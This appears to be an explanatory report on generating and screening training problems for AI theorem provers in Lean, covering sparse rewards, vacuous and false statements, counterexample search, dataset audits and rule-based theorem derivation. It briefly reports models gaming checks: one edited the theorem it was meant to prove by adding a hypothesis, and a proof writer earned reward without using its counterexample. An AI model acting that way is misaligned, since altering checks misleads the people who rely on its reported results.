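# Generating new training problems for AI theorem provers

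## Why a theorem prover runs out of problems it can learn from

An AI theorem prover is a language model that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that an ordinary program can check every step. This checker is part of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Provers learn mostly by trial and error. The model tries to prove a statement, the checker accepts or rejects the proof, and training makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. This requires many statements that the model can prove sometimes but not always, and people have written only a limited number of these in formal languages. Researchers have therefore turned to generating new ones by applying fixed rules, asking language models for variants of known problems, reusing pieces of failed proofs, and training a model to pose problems for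 the prover.

### Statements, proofs and a yes-or-no reward

Here is a small theorem in Lean, with its proof.

```lean
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two real numbers, a and b, and the claim, 2ab ≤ a² + b², comes after the colon. Everything before that colon is given, and can include hypotheses, such as that a is positive. The second line is the proof, which consists of one tactic, a command that carries out a proof step. The tactic `nlinarith` searches for a derivation of an inequality, and the brackets give it a fact to use. Here that fact is (a − b)² ≥ 0, which holds because a square is never negative. Expanding the square and rearranging gives the claim.

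Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that Lean runs a proof one tactic at a time and keeps track of the goals still open. The proof is complete when no goals remain. The tactic `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, which lets people leave gaps while they work, so a finished proof must not contain it.

For training, the verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0, so a proof that goes wrong in its last step gets the same 0 as gibberish. Tsoukalas and colleagues needed finer distinctions to rank unfinished attempts, so they had to use language models as judges.

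Acceptance also means only that the proof establishes this formal statement, barring bugs in the checker (Lean has had at least one). It doesn't show that the statement expresses what its author meant or that anyone should care about it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, argues that Lean code carries an important signal but that readers should run some tests first if an AI wrote it.

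The simplest way to train on these rewards is expert iteration, which starts from a list of statements without proofs. The model samples, say, 32 proofs for each statement, the checker rejects the invalid ones, and the model trains on the rest. The improved model then repeats the process. Reinforcement learning in general uses the same results from the checker, but it can also learn from rejected proofs by making the model less likely to produce them. Much of the appeal of both methods is that they don't need human-written proofs.

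Three measures of success are common. The pass rate of a statement is the share of a prover's sampled proofs of it that the checker accepts. It depends on both the statement and the prover, so it changes as the prover trains. Pass@k is the share of a set of statements for which at least one of k sampled proofs succeeds. The cumulative solve rate is the share of a set that the prover has proved at least once during a training run.

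### Where the statements come from

Mathlib, the main human-written library for Lean, is the obvious first source of problems. Its theorems come with proofs, so it is good for training by imitation. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a paper on training one model both to pose and to prove statements, used statement-proof pairs from Mathlib to get its model started. Mathlib is less useful for learning by trial and error, because a model that has trained on a theorem's proof may simply reproduce it. The same is true of most other finished formalizations, such as those in Lean Pool, a collection of 406 projects outside Mathlib's scope with about 14.9 million lines of Lean.

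So researchers turned to the much larger stock of mathematics written in ordinary language and had models translate it into formal language, which is called autoformalization. The most important dataset for the experiments of 2024 and 2025 is LeanWorkbook, which began as about 140,000 pairs of an informal problem and a Lean version. Dong and Ma kept one Lean version per problem, which left 89,221 statements, a large portion of them inequalities. Goedel-Pset, a larger dataset from the work on the Goedel-Prover models, was also made by autoformalization. Both datasets supply statements without proofs, which is what expert iteration needs.

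Translating more theorems from research-level mathematics often also requires defining concepts that Mathlib does not yet include. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested frontier models on 341 formalization tasks from 24 advanced sources. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether the model could build the missing definitions and lemmas.

The other difficulty is that many translated statements are false. Dong and Ma checked by hand a random sample of 20 LeanWorkbook statements that their prover had failed to prove in a whole training run. The Lean version matched the informal text in 16 cases, but only 7 of the 20 statements were provable as written.

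All four mistranslations were among the 13. In one, the source text has xy, meaning x times y, but the Lean version treats "xy" as a single variable. The translator rendered the other nine statements faithfully and they are still false, so most of the errors come from the source texts. People who write mathematics for other people leave things out. One LeanWorkbook entry states that f(f(x) + 1) = f(x) + 1 for every function f on the real numbers, presumably because the sentence came from the middle of a solution where f was a particular function. Another statement is an inequality that holds for positive numbers, but the source text omits that condition, and the inequality fails at (−0.5, 1, 1).

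Lean's own conventions can also make a statement false. Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0, so a formula that a human reader would take to exclude x = 0 still applies there. One of the 20 statements is that if x + y + z = 3, then x² + y² + z² + 3 ≤ 2(1/x² + 1/y² + 1/z²). With x = y = 0 and z = 3, this becomes 12 ≤ 2/9, which is false.

The audit gives an estimate of the highest solve rate any prover could reach on this dataset. The prover had solved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. If 7 in 20 of the remaining 71.5% are provable, the maximum cumulative solve rate is about 28.5 + 0.35 × 71.5 = 53.5%. Because a sample of 20 is small, Dong and Ma's 95% confidence interval for this maximum is wide, from 38.7% to 68.5%.

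Even 7 seems slightly too high, because one of the seven is false as stated in Lean. It claims that if a and b are distinct natural numbers and a + b divides a² + b², then ab + 4 is at most the fourth power of their greatest common divisor. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy the conditions, but the claim then becomes 4 ≤ 1.

LeanWorkbook is fairly typical in this respect. In *Numina Fuse*, a paper about a tool for formalizing mathematics, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) cite a review of miniF2F, a widely used benchmark of high-school competition problems, that found mismatches in more than half of the benchmark's formal statements. Automatic filters help but don't solve the problem. In *TheoremForge*, Tao and Xu (2026) ran a specialist translator followed by a specialist prover on 100 problems from two collections. The translator produced Lean code that compiled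 for 92% of the problems in one collection and 76% in the other, but only 15% of all the problems ended with both a proof and a statement that a panel of language models judged faithful. Some of the failures were false statements and some were true statements that were too hard for the prover, and it is difficult to tell them apart.

### The arithmetic of sparse rewards

Suppose a statement has pass rate p and the prover samples k proofs independently. Each one fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

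1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is very small, this is close to kp.

Dong and Ma's experiment with Isabelle shows how small p can get. They used a language model to translate LeanWorkbook from Lean to Isabelle. At one checkpoint (a saved state of the prover partway through training), the prover had solved 11.4% of the set, and about 79,000 statements remained. It sampled 32 proofs for each remaining statement, about 2.5 million in total, and the checker accepted 131 of them.

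That is an average pass rate of 131 / 2,500,000, or 0.0052%, about one accepted proof per 19,000 attempts. With k = 32, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.000052)^32 ≈ 0.0017, so a statement with the average pass rate has about a 1 in 600 chance of yielding a proof in a round. The round produced new proofs for at most 131 statements, and for fewer if some statements had more than one accepted proof. Training on so few proofs had almost no effect, and expert iteration stalled.

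Solving these statements by sampling more would take a lot of compute. At that pass rate, an even chance of one success takes about 13,000 samples (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by p). For 79,000 statements, that is about a billion proofs, compared with 300 million in the entire Isabelle run. The average pass rate also makes the problem look easier than it is, because a false statement has p = 0 and no number of samples will prove it. If the audit of the Lean statements carries over, about 46.5% of the dataset is unprovable. Those statements would make up slightly more than half of what was still unproved at that checkpoint, so around half of the 2.5 million attempts would have gone to statements that have no proof.

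Earlier work showed the same pattern. Dong and Ma cite a 2024 study in which Wu and colleagues used expert iteration on LeanWorkbook and reached a solve rate of 13.2%, but 98.5% of the sampling compute produced no successful proof.

Statements with a pass rate near 1 are not much use either. In expert iteration, a statement that the prover always solves only adds accepted proofs that the model already writes reliably. Dong and Ma regard accepted proofs as trivial when the statement's pass rate is one half or more, and leave them out of the prover's training data.

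In reinforcement learning the loss of signal at both ends can be exact. Many methods compare the reward of each proof with the average reward for the same statement, and adjust the model according to the difference. If a share p of the proofs succeeds, each accepted proof scores 1 − p and each rejected one scores −p. The average of the squared scores is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and greatest when p is one half. The table works this out for several pass rates, with 32 samples per statement.

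| Pass rate p | Expected accepted proofs | Chance of at least one | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0052% | 0.0017 | 0.17% | 0.00005 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 27.5% | 0.0099 |
| 25% | 8 | 99.99% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 16 | almost 100% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 32 | 100% | 0 |

The last column shows how much the rewards vary, not how valuable a statement is. A rare proof of a hard statement may well teach the model more than many proofs of a routine one. But a statement gives no signal unless its rewards vary.

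As provers get stronger, problems that were too hard for them to learn from can become too easy. In early 2025, Dong and Ma set a record on PutnamBench, a benchmark from the Putnam university competition, by solving 8 of 644 problems. By autumn 2026, several systems had reported proofs of all 672 problems in the benchmark, and Asher and colleagues describe miniF2F as effectively solved. Benchmark scores from 2024 and 2025 are therefore better for comparing training methods than for judging what provers can do now. On open questions, the system of Tsoukalas and colleagues resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences.

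A prover of this strength solves most of the old competition problems too often for them to be useful in training, and it still finds no proofs for most open problems. Dong and Ma also argue more generally that the difficulty of the training statements limits what a model can learn from them. They think it unlikely that a model would pick up college-level techniques from high-school problems alone, or solve open problems after training only on graduate-level ones. They did not test this argument directly, but it suggests that a larger set of similar problems would not be enough.

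### What a new statement has to be

A generated statement has to meet several conditions before it is worth a prover's time, and the checker can settle only some of them.

A new problem must be well-formed, meaning that Lean can parse it and that the objects in it have compatible types. Lean can check this almost immediately. The problem must also be provable. Changing ≤ to < in the theorem above gives a well-formed statement that fails whenever a = b. If Lean accepts a proof, we know the statement is provable, but we learn very little from a failed search, since the statement may be false or just hard. Sometimes a counterexample or a proof of the negation can show that it is false.

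A statement should be neither too easy nor too hard for the current prover. One can estimate its difficulty by sampling a batch of proofs and computing the pass rate. The estimate goes out of date as the prover learns, because the prover may now always solve a problem that was useful ten rounds ago.

It should not be vacuous. A vacuous statement has contradictory hypotheses, from which any conclusion follows. If the theorem above also assumed that a² < 0, one could use that assumption to prove 2ab ≤ a² + b², but also 1 = 2. People and models make this mistake in serious work. Asher and colleagues describe an example from a formalization of the proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. The Lean version of a proposition about families of tubes assumed that the convex hull of such a family is exactly a plank, which is never true. An AI agent proved the Lean version, and the checker correctly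 accepted the proof, but the result did not apply to any family of tubes.

Finally, practice on the statement should raise the prover's pass rate on other statements that somebody wants proved. The inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b² + 17 is true, well-formed and not vacuous, but a prover that can already prove 2ab ≤ a² + b² would learn next to nothing from it. This condition is the hardest to check. The direct test is to train on the statement and measure how the pass rate on other statements changes, which takes far more compute than running the checker.

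## Vacuous, trivial and false statements, and the tests for them

Lean checks only whether a proof proves its statement, so a prover gets the same reward for proving 1 = 1 as for proving a deep theorem. Anyone who trains on generated statements therefore has to screen them by other means, and none of the available tests catches every vacuous, trivial or false statement.

Most statements have the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)", where x stands for all the variables, H for the hypotheses taken together and C for the conclusion. Such a statement can be a bad training problem in six ways.

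```lean
-- Contradictory hypotheses
theorem contradictory (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x > 2) (h₂ : x < 1) : x ^ 2 = 17 := by
  exfalso
  linarith

-- The conclusion restates a hypothesis
theorem restated (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 > 5) : 5 < x ^ 2 := h

-- Results of Lean's conventions
theorem convention_div (x : ℝ) : x / 0 = 0 := div_zero x
theorem convention_sub : (2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0 := rfl

-- A renamed copy
theorem renamed (u v : ℝ) : 2 * u * v ≤ u ^ 2 + v ^ 2 := two_mul_le u v

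-- A hard claim joined by "or" to an easy one
theorem padded (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : n > 2) :
    (∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n) ∨ n < n + 1 :=
  Or.inr (Nat.lt_add_one n)

-- A false statement
theorem false_claim (x : ℝ) : x ≤ x ^ 2 := by sorry
```

In `contradictory`, the tactic `exfalso` replaces the conclusion with `False`, which can't be proved unless the hypotheses contradict each other. The tactic `linarith` then derives `False` from x > 2 and x < 1, without using x² = 17. `restated` only writes an inequality the other way around. The two convention theorems use Lean's rules for division by zero and for subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at 0. `renamed` is the earlier inequality `two_mul_le` with new letters. The left half of `padded` is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, but the proof only proves the right half. The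 last statement fails at x = 1/2.

A false statement only wastes compute. The other five can earn a reward, which is arguably worse, because training then makes useless proofs more likely. (Contradictory hypotheses are legitimate in one place, the subgoals inside a proof by contradiction.)

Most published error rates come from autoformalization, where many mistakes produce true and sensible statements that don't match the source text. Statements invented by a conjecturer have no source text, so only the counts of false, vacuous and trivial statements are relevant to them.

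### Deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses

The test for contradictory hypotheses is to replace a statement's conclusion with `False` and have a prover or a set of tactics try to prove the result. If the checker accepts a proof, the hypotheses are contradictory and the statement is discarded. *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024), an early paper on training with autoformalized problems, rejected statements with contradictory hypotheses and had a model grade the quality of each statement. The two filters left 712,073 statements.

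For statements that already have a proof, *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses a version of the test that takes less compute. It replaces the conclusion with an opaque symbol, about which Lean has no information, and runs the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. This version should suit training well, since a vacuous statement does harm only once the prover has proved it.

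The vacuity test was the only check that caught a faulty Lean translation of a theorem about the Fresnel integral C(z), a function from optics. C(z) has infinitely many zeros in the quadrant of the complex plane where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The source lists those zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed a list of all of them with increasing real parts. No such list exists, because the quadrant contains zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first. Every language model that Mei and Douglas tried as a judge rated the translation faithful, and the proof compiled.

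Definitions can cause the same problem. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with a Lean formalization, points out that its main theorems would hold vacuously if its definitions described no object, or if the results it borrows from the literature were false as formalized. So the team had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger theorem than they thought reachable, or to refute one of the borrowed results. Success at either would have revealed a problem in the code.

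Few measurements of these tests exist. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for reviewing Lean statements on a set of 1,527 labeled statements. For each statement, the tool tried nine automatic tactics on the version ending in `False` and searched for counterexamples by random testing. It flagged 47 statements, 41 for a counterexample and six for contradictory hypotheses. Only two of the 47 were labeled "faithful". The tool was also right to flag these two, which are versions of the same textbook exercise and are both false at n = 0.

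The tests are therefore very reliable when they flag a statement, but not when they pass one. The labelled set included four deliberately vacuous statements, and the tests found three. The paper also reports that the tool caught only 5 to 8% of all unfaithful translations, depending on how strictly one counts. This low rate matters less for generated problems, because most of the missed translations were true, consistent statements whose meaning differed from the original.

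A proof of `False` from a hypothesis H shows that H is contradictory, but a failed search doesn't show that H is consistent, because a longer search or a stronger prover might still find a proof. This asymmetry is unavoidable, since no algorithm can decide for every H whether it is contradictory. For example, suppose H is that a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The statement is vacuous exactly when the equation has no such solution, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for every polynomial equation.

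We can prove that a statement is not vacuous by finding an x that satisfies H. For example, if the hypotheses are x > 2 and x < 5, Lean can check that x = 3 satisfies both. We can search for such an example and for a contradiction at the same time. When both searches fail, the dataset's builder has to choose between losing some good problems and keeping some bad ones.

### Proving the negation

To show that a statement is false, one proves its negation, which is that some x satisfies the hypotheses H(x) but not the conclusion C(x). Such an x is a counterexample. Because a counterexample satisfies the hypotheses, a false statement is never vacuous.

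Trying concrete values is the test that takes the least computation. Che and colleagues give the example n − m + m = n, for natural numbers with m ≤ n. Without the hypothesis m ≤ n, random testing finds the counterexample n = 0 and m = 1, because 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1 in Lean. The check took 0.4 seconds.

For formulas with real or complex numbers, Mei and Douglas translate the Lean statement into a numerical library and evaluate both sides at sampled points. They tried this on *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a dataset of graduate-level problems with Lean translations. The test flagged 41 items labeled correct in the dataset, and expert review found a defect in every one.

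One of these items concerns a function f that is analytic on a neighbourhood of the closed unit disk, with f(0) ≠ 0. It claims that a single constant C works for every m in the bound

|1 − Tₘ(z)| ≤ C|z|^(m+1),

where Tₘ is the Taylor polynomial of f(z)/f(0) up to degree m. Take f(z) = e^z and m = 1. Then T₁(z) = 1 + z, and the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|², or C ≥ 1/|z|. No constant can satisfy this as z approaches 0. The Lean version renders the source faithfully, so the language models that compared the two saw nothing wrong.

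A statement that fails only at a few isolated points will usually pass a test that samples points. Sampling also doesn't apply to most statements about groups or topological spaces.

A prover can try to prove the negation of those statements directly. *FormalMATH* (2025), which built a large benchmark by autoformalization, rewrites "not for every x" as "there is an x such that not" and gives the result to a language-model prover. This removed 1.6% of the statements, a figure that is low partly because the search missed some false ones. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran its own automatic checks on the 5,560 problems of the published benchmark and found another 55 counterexamples.

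A prover may also disprove a statement it was asked to prove. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a machine-translated problem about four different primes, in which the hypotheses force the sum of the primes to be 17 but the conclusion is that it equals 190. The agent detected the mismatch and proved the negation. The paper calls the premises contradictory, but 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy them, so the statement is false rather than vacuous, and the vacuity test would have missed it.

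### Training a model to find counterexamples

Provers see few disproofs in training, although some, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, do learn from them. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated problems for training provers to disprove statements.

One method starts from a proved theorem with at least two hypotheses: for every x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x). It then deletes H₁. If H₁ was essential, the remaining statement is false, and some x satisfies H₂(x) but not C(x). The training problem is to find such an x and prove in Lean that it works. A program first removes any hypotheses that the known proof never uses, since deleting one of those would leave a true statement. Some of the generated problems still have no solution, because a hypothesis can be used in one proof and yet be unnecessary.

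The method turned 321,929 seed theorems into 575,039 problems. About two thirds of the seeds were intermediate claims from proofs that models had written for PutnamBench, and the rest came from Mathlib, LeanWorkbook and miniF2F.

Qwen3 8B proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B writes the Lean proof. Both models learn by expert iteration. Because successes are rare on hard problems, Li and colleagues added partial credit. Any counterexample must violate H₁, since otherwise the original theorem would apply and C would hold. A proof that some x violates H₁ therefore counts for 0.2, and a proof of the full target counts for 0.8. On 3,000 held-out problems, models trained with partial credit reached a pass@1 of about 49%, compared with 43% without it. With nine attempts per problem, the success rates were 54% and 47%.

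The table gives the number of problems solved on three further benchmarks.

| Source of the problems | Problems | Best other model, 1 attempt | Trained models, 1 attempt | Trained models, 9 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks of counterexamples | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 302 |
| Steps in model-written proofs | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 295 |
| Faulty translations of theorems | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 313 |

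The improvement over other provers is large, but this is still far from a dependable filter. Nine attempts refuted only about a tenth of the translations in the last row, which the paper describes as unprovable.

Most of the improvement seems to come from better proof writing rather than better counterexamples. Replacing only the proof writer with its trained version raised pass@1 on the held-out problems from 26.2% to 47.2%, while replacing only the proposer raised it to 30.9%. Li and colleagues add that the proof writer often does not use the proposed counterexample, and it can earn the reward without doing so.

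In the paper's worked example, the seed theorem concludes that x(14) ≠ 523, so a counterexample must have x(14) = 523. In an earlier draft, the problem given to the models required x(14) ≠ 523, which is the theorem's conclusion rather than its negation. The revised paper corrects this and keeps the model outputs from the draft, labelled as answers to the wrong problem. If the training and test problems contained the same mistake, the scores measure a different and probably easier task than finding counterexamples.

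### Cheap tactics, spare hypotheses and copies

Trivial statements can be removed by running a fixed list of automatic tactics on each statement, with a few seconds per tactic, and discarding any statement that a tactic proves. Che and colleagues' list includes `simp`, which simplifies with known facts, `omega`, which handles linear arithmetic on whole numbers, and `aesop`, a general proof search. Such a list removes `restated`, `padded` and both convention theorems, and it also removes `contradictory` if `linarith` or `nlinarith` is added.

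How much the filter removes depends on the model that wrote the statements. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applied one fixed list of tactics to statements from a smaller and a larger version of the same model. The two models' statements compiled equally often, but the proved coverage was 79% for the smaller model and 64% for the larger.

A text search can catch some trivial statements. *Lean-GAP* (2026) searches for eleven patterns, such as a conclusion that is just `True`, or "there is an x such that True". These empty existence claims appeared between 2 and 66 times, depending on the model. Another pattern is a helper definition with `sorry` in place of its content, so that every theorem using it is about an unspecified object.

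Mei and Douglas also test whether `rfl` (which proves that something equals itself) or `simp` closes a statement. On two datasets without proofs, their vacuity check could only use this test. It flagged 27 statements, 13 of which were correct but had easy proofs. Those 13 are false alarms when judging translations, but they are probably worth flagging in a training set, because a capable prover learns little from vacuous or easy statements.

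The filter can keep poor statements and discard useful ones. It passes statements that the tactics narrowly fail to prove, so replacing n < n + 1 in `padded` with a slightly harder fact may be enough to get it through. Long training runs can push a conjecturer toward "or" conclusions like this one. Human libraries also contain many lemmas with one-line proofs that later theorems need, and a strict filter would discard them.

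Lean's conventions require a different kind of check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for risky operations, such as division, try to prove that they are safe (for division, that the divisor is not zero), and report a warning if the proof fails. Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, the programs gave 1,518 warnings about division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. Many of these are harmless, since the needed condition may be stated somewhere the programs don't check. On one benchmark, a language model that reread the context cut the warnings by 35% without dropping any confirmed defects.

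One can also delete each hypothesis in turn and rerun the original proof. If the proof still works, the hypothesis was not needed. When Che and colleagues also counted redundant hypotheses as warnings, their tool flagged 85 statements. Ten of these were labelled "faithful", and eight of those ten simply had a redundant hypothesis. A redundant hypothesis does not make a statement false, but it is a sign of needless complication, which matters more for generated problems than for translated ones.

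The usual first step in finding duplicates is to normalize the text. A program removes comments and spaces, renames the variables in order of appearance, and compares the results. This catches `renamed` but misses a copy in different notation. A better method compares elaborated statements, the form Lean produces after expanding the notation and filling in everything the writer left implicit. Che and colleagues compute a short fingerprint of the elaborated statement that ignores variable names.

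They developed it to track changes rather than find copies, but their data show how comparing text differs from comparing elaborated forms. In 229 pairs of successive Mathlib revisions, the text of 54 statements changed while the elaborated form stayed the same, so a text comparison would count them all as new. For another 78 theorems, the text stayed the same although the elaborated form, or a definition it depends on, had changed.

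Even the fingerprint misses a copy with its hypotheses in a different order, or with both sides multiplied by 2. A true statement follows from anything, so any two true statements are provably equivalent, and so are any two false ones. Testing for equivalence is therefore informative only if the proof has to be short and direct, and the limit on the proof then determines what counts as a copy. People also find equivalence hard to judge. For *SemantEq* (2026), a tool for comparing formal statements, reviewers rechecked human labels on a set of 1,303 pairs and changed 102 from equivalent to not equivalent.

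### Language models as judges

A language model can judge things no tactic can, such as whether a statement is pointless, but it can also be wrong without any sign of it. Mei and Douglas measured what they call the accepted-error rate, the share of incorrect statements among those a method accepts.

| Method | Special functions | *Beyond Compilation* | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
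| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 31.0% | 9.2% | 21.4% |
| Model judges with numerical and vacuity tests | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |

Adding the mechanical tests and a second round of judging helps a good deal, but it also flags more correct statements. On the special-function statements, the combination flagged 45.1% of the correct ones, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. That may be acceptable when the supply of generated statements is nearly unlimited and keeping a bad one does more harm than losing a good one.

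A model judge that looks for specific faults tends to raise too many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 descriptions of six types of error and 92 problems with known labels. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. In Che and colleagues' graduate-level set of 143 statements, a smaller open model flagged 78, 40 of them correctly, while the mechanical tests flagged eight, seven of them correctly.

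These judges mostly compared a Lean statement with its source. The "degeneracy gate" in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, is closer to what generated problems need. Six AI jurors, three from each of two model families, check for vacuous assumptions, trivial examples that satisfy the claim, and other ways to satisfy the wording without doing the intended mathematics. A statement needs at least two votes from each family to pass. The design is sensible, but the models can all miss the same flaw, as the Fresnel theorem shows.

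Small differences between judges mean little, because the reference labels can themselves be wrong. *Fyan* (2026) compared its own judge with a plain language-model judge on 300 pairs that experts had labelled. In the cases where only one judge was right, the plain judge was right 45 times and Fyan's 22 times. After a second check of the labels, the plain judge was right 24 times and Fyan's 43 times.

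### What audits of formal datasets found

*Ground False*, a 2026 workshop paper, has the figures most relevant to training. It audited 367 statements from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, and found 104 of them (28%) mathematically false. Another 100 were not false but did not match their source. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found an error in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, and most of the problems were simpler than the originals. According to *ReForm* (2025), a formal version can be simpler because it states the answer that the contestant was supposed to find.

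Careful human work lowers the error rate, but not to near zero. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people formalized and reviewed by hand. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 files. In seven more, the original Annals paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team corrected all of these before release. The dataset paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, has merged 511 corrections.

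Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, give the best breakdown by cause. They audited CLEVER, a benchmark that asks for programs with Lean proofs of correctness, and found 80 of its 161 reference specifications arguably wrong. The benchmark's authors accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the cause was a slip in writing Lean rather than a misunderstanding of the task:

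- In 15 specifications "P and Q" stands where the writer meant "if P then Q", so that no program can satisfy the specification on inputs where P fails.
- Twelve lack parentheses. Lean reads A ∧ B → C as "if A and B, then C", which may leave the condition on C with no force.
- Four go wrong through the cut-off arithmetic of natural numbers.
- Three contain an "or" with a trivially true half, and two claim the existence of something that always exists, such as a set with no elements.

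A conjecturer writes in the same language and can make the same mistakes. Comparing two specifications doesn't always reveal these mistakes, either. CLEVER accepts a model's specification if it is provably equivalent to the reference, and in two cases the proof succeeded because no program could satisfy either specification.

Contradictory hypotheses seem to be much rarer than false statements, although weak tests may explain some of the difference. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The statement assumed that N was the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But the definition of "period" was so loose that `simp` could prove that any number was one, so the hypothesis was impossible to satisfy.

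Their checkers produced 398 findings with a machine-checked certificate in 10,318 problems, which include several versions of the same benchmarks. Half of the findings were uses of `axiom` or `sorry`, which allow a statement to be used as a fact without proof. The other half amount to about two per hundred problems, far below the 28% in *Ground False*, which also used language models and human review. The gap roughly indicates how much the automatic tests miss, though the datasets differ.

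Defects in existing datasets affect both the problems generated from them and provers' scores. A variant usually inherits most of its seed's hypotheses, so if the seed's hypotheses contradict each other, the variant's will too unless the change removes the conflict. Variants of false seeds are less predictable, because an added hypothesis can make the statement true. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 unprovable problems with proven defects, neither solved any. After correction, one solved three and the other two.

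### Checking the proof a second time

Even when a statement has no faults, a fault in the software around the proof may give a prover credit for an invalid proof. The remedy is to check every accepted proof again, independently, with the kernel, the small program at the core of Lean's checker. After auditing their own results, Vamshi and Yang (2026) conclude in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* that without this step, successful compilation is not sufficient evidence that a proof is valid.

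*ProofEvolve* (2026) checked machine-written proofs of LeanWorkbook statements by running each in a fresh process with fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib. The kernel had to accept the proof for exactly the original statement, with no gaps, and the proof could use only Lean's three standard axioms. 20,554 pairs of statements and proofs passed.

The requirement about the original statement matters in practice. One of the models in Sosso and colleagues' study often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove, so their software had to restore the original text before scoring the attempt. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu distinguish the validity of the proof, the match between statement and source, and the vacuity of the problem, because a failure in any one of them can make a prover's score misleading.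 They run four checks and combine the results into a single measure.

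## Deriving new theorems by rule from existing ones

Suppose we have proved that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1, and also that x³ > 0 implies x > 0. Together these give a new theorem, that x² = 1 and x³ > 0 imply x = 1, and joining their proofs proves it. A program can derive millions of theorems this way without a prover. Each comes with a proof, so it can't be false, and training on it doesn't depend on a rare successful proof attempt. Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, point out that this is much easier than proving, because a generator can stop at any theorem it comes across instead of having to reach a particular one.

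Theorems derived by these rules are always true, but they can be useless. For example, if we combine the theorem that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1 with the fact that x = 5 implies x > 0, we get the theorem that x² = 1 and x = 5 imply x = 1. This is vacuous because no x satisfies both conditions. Wang and Deng saw no easy way to exclude such combinations.

### One rewriting step in full

One simple rule changes part of a theorem with the help of another theorem. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Alchemy*, applied it to the whole of Mathlib. To see how it works, take the earlier theorem `two_mul_le`, 2ab ≤ a² + b², and the Mathlib theorem `max_eq_left_iff`, by which max(x, y) = x exactly when y ≤ x. Together they give this variant:

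```lean
example (a b : ℝ) : max (a ^ 2 + b ^ 2) (2 * a * b) = a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
  rw [← max_eq_left_iff] at h
  exact h
```

The new conclusion is that the larger of a² + b² and 2ab is a² + b². Its proof follows a fixed pattern, starting by restating the old conclusion as `h` and copying in the old proof. The tactic `rw` then rewrites `h` into the new conclusion (the arrow makes Lean apply the equivalence from right to left), and `exact h` completes the proof.

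The program can also replace a hypothesis with any condition that implies it. The new proof first derives the old hypothesis, then continues as before. In one of the paper's examples, the seed assumes that a natural number s is at least 1. The variant instead assumes that s divides some n > 0, which implies s ≥ 1. The tactic for this kind of step is `apply`.

For each theorem, the program had Lean try other library theorems one at a time and kept the combinations that worked. This search took 14 days on 4,096 processor cores for `rw` and 7 days on 2,048 cores for `apply`. The program then wrote out the new statements and proofs for Lean to check. About 56% of 5.1 million rewrites and 37% of 9.5 million applications passed. Many of the failures probably occurred because the program edits the text of a theorem in a way that doesn't handle problems such as clashing variable names well. Mathlib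 grew from 110,657 theorems to 6,326,649.

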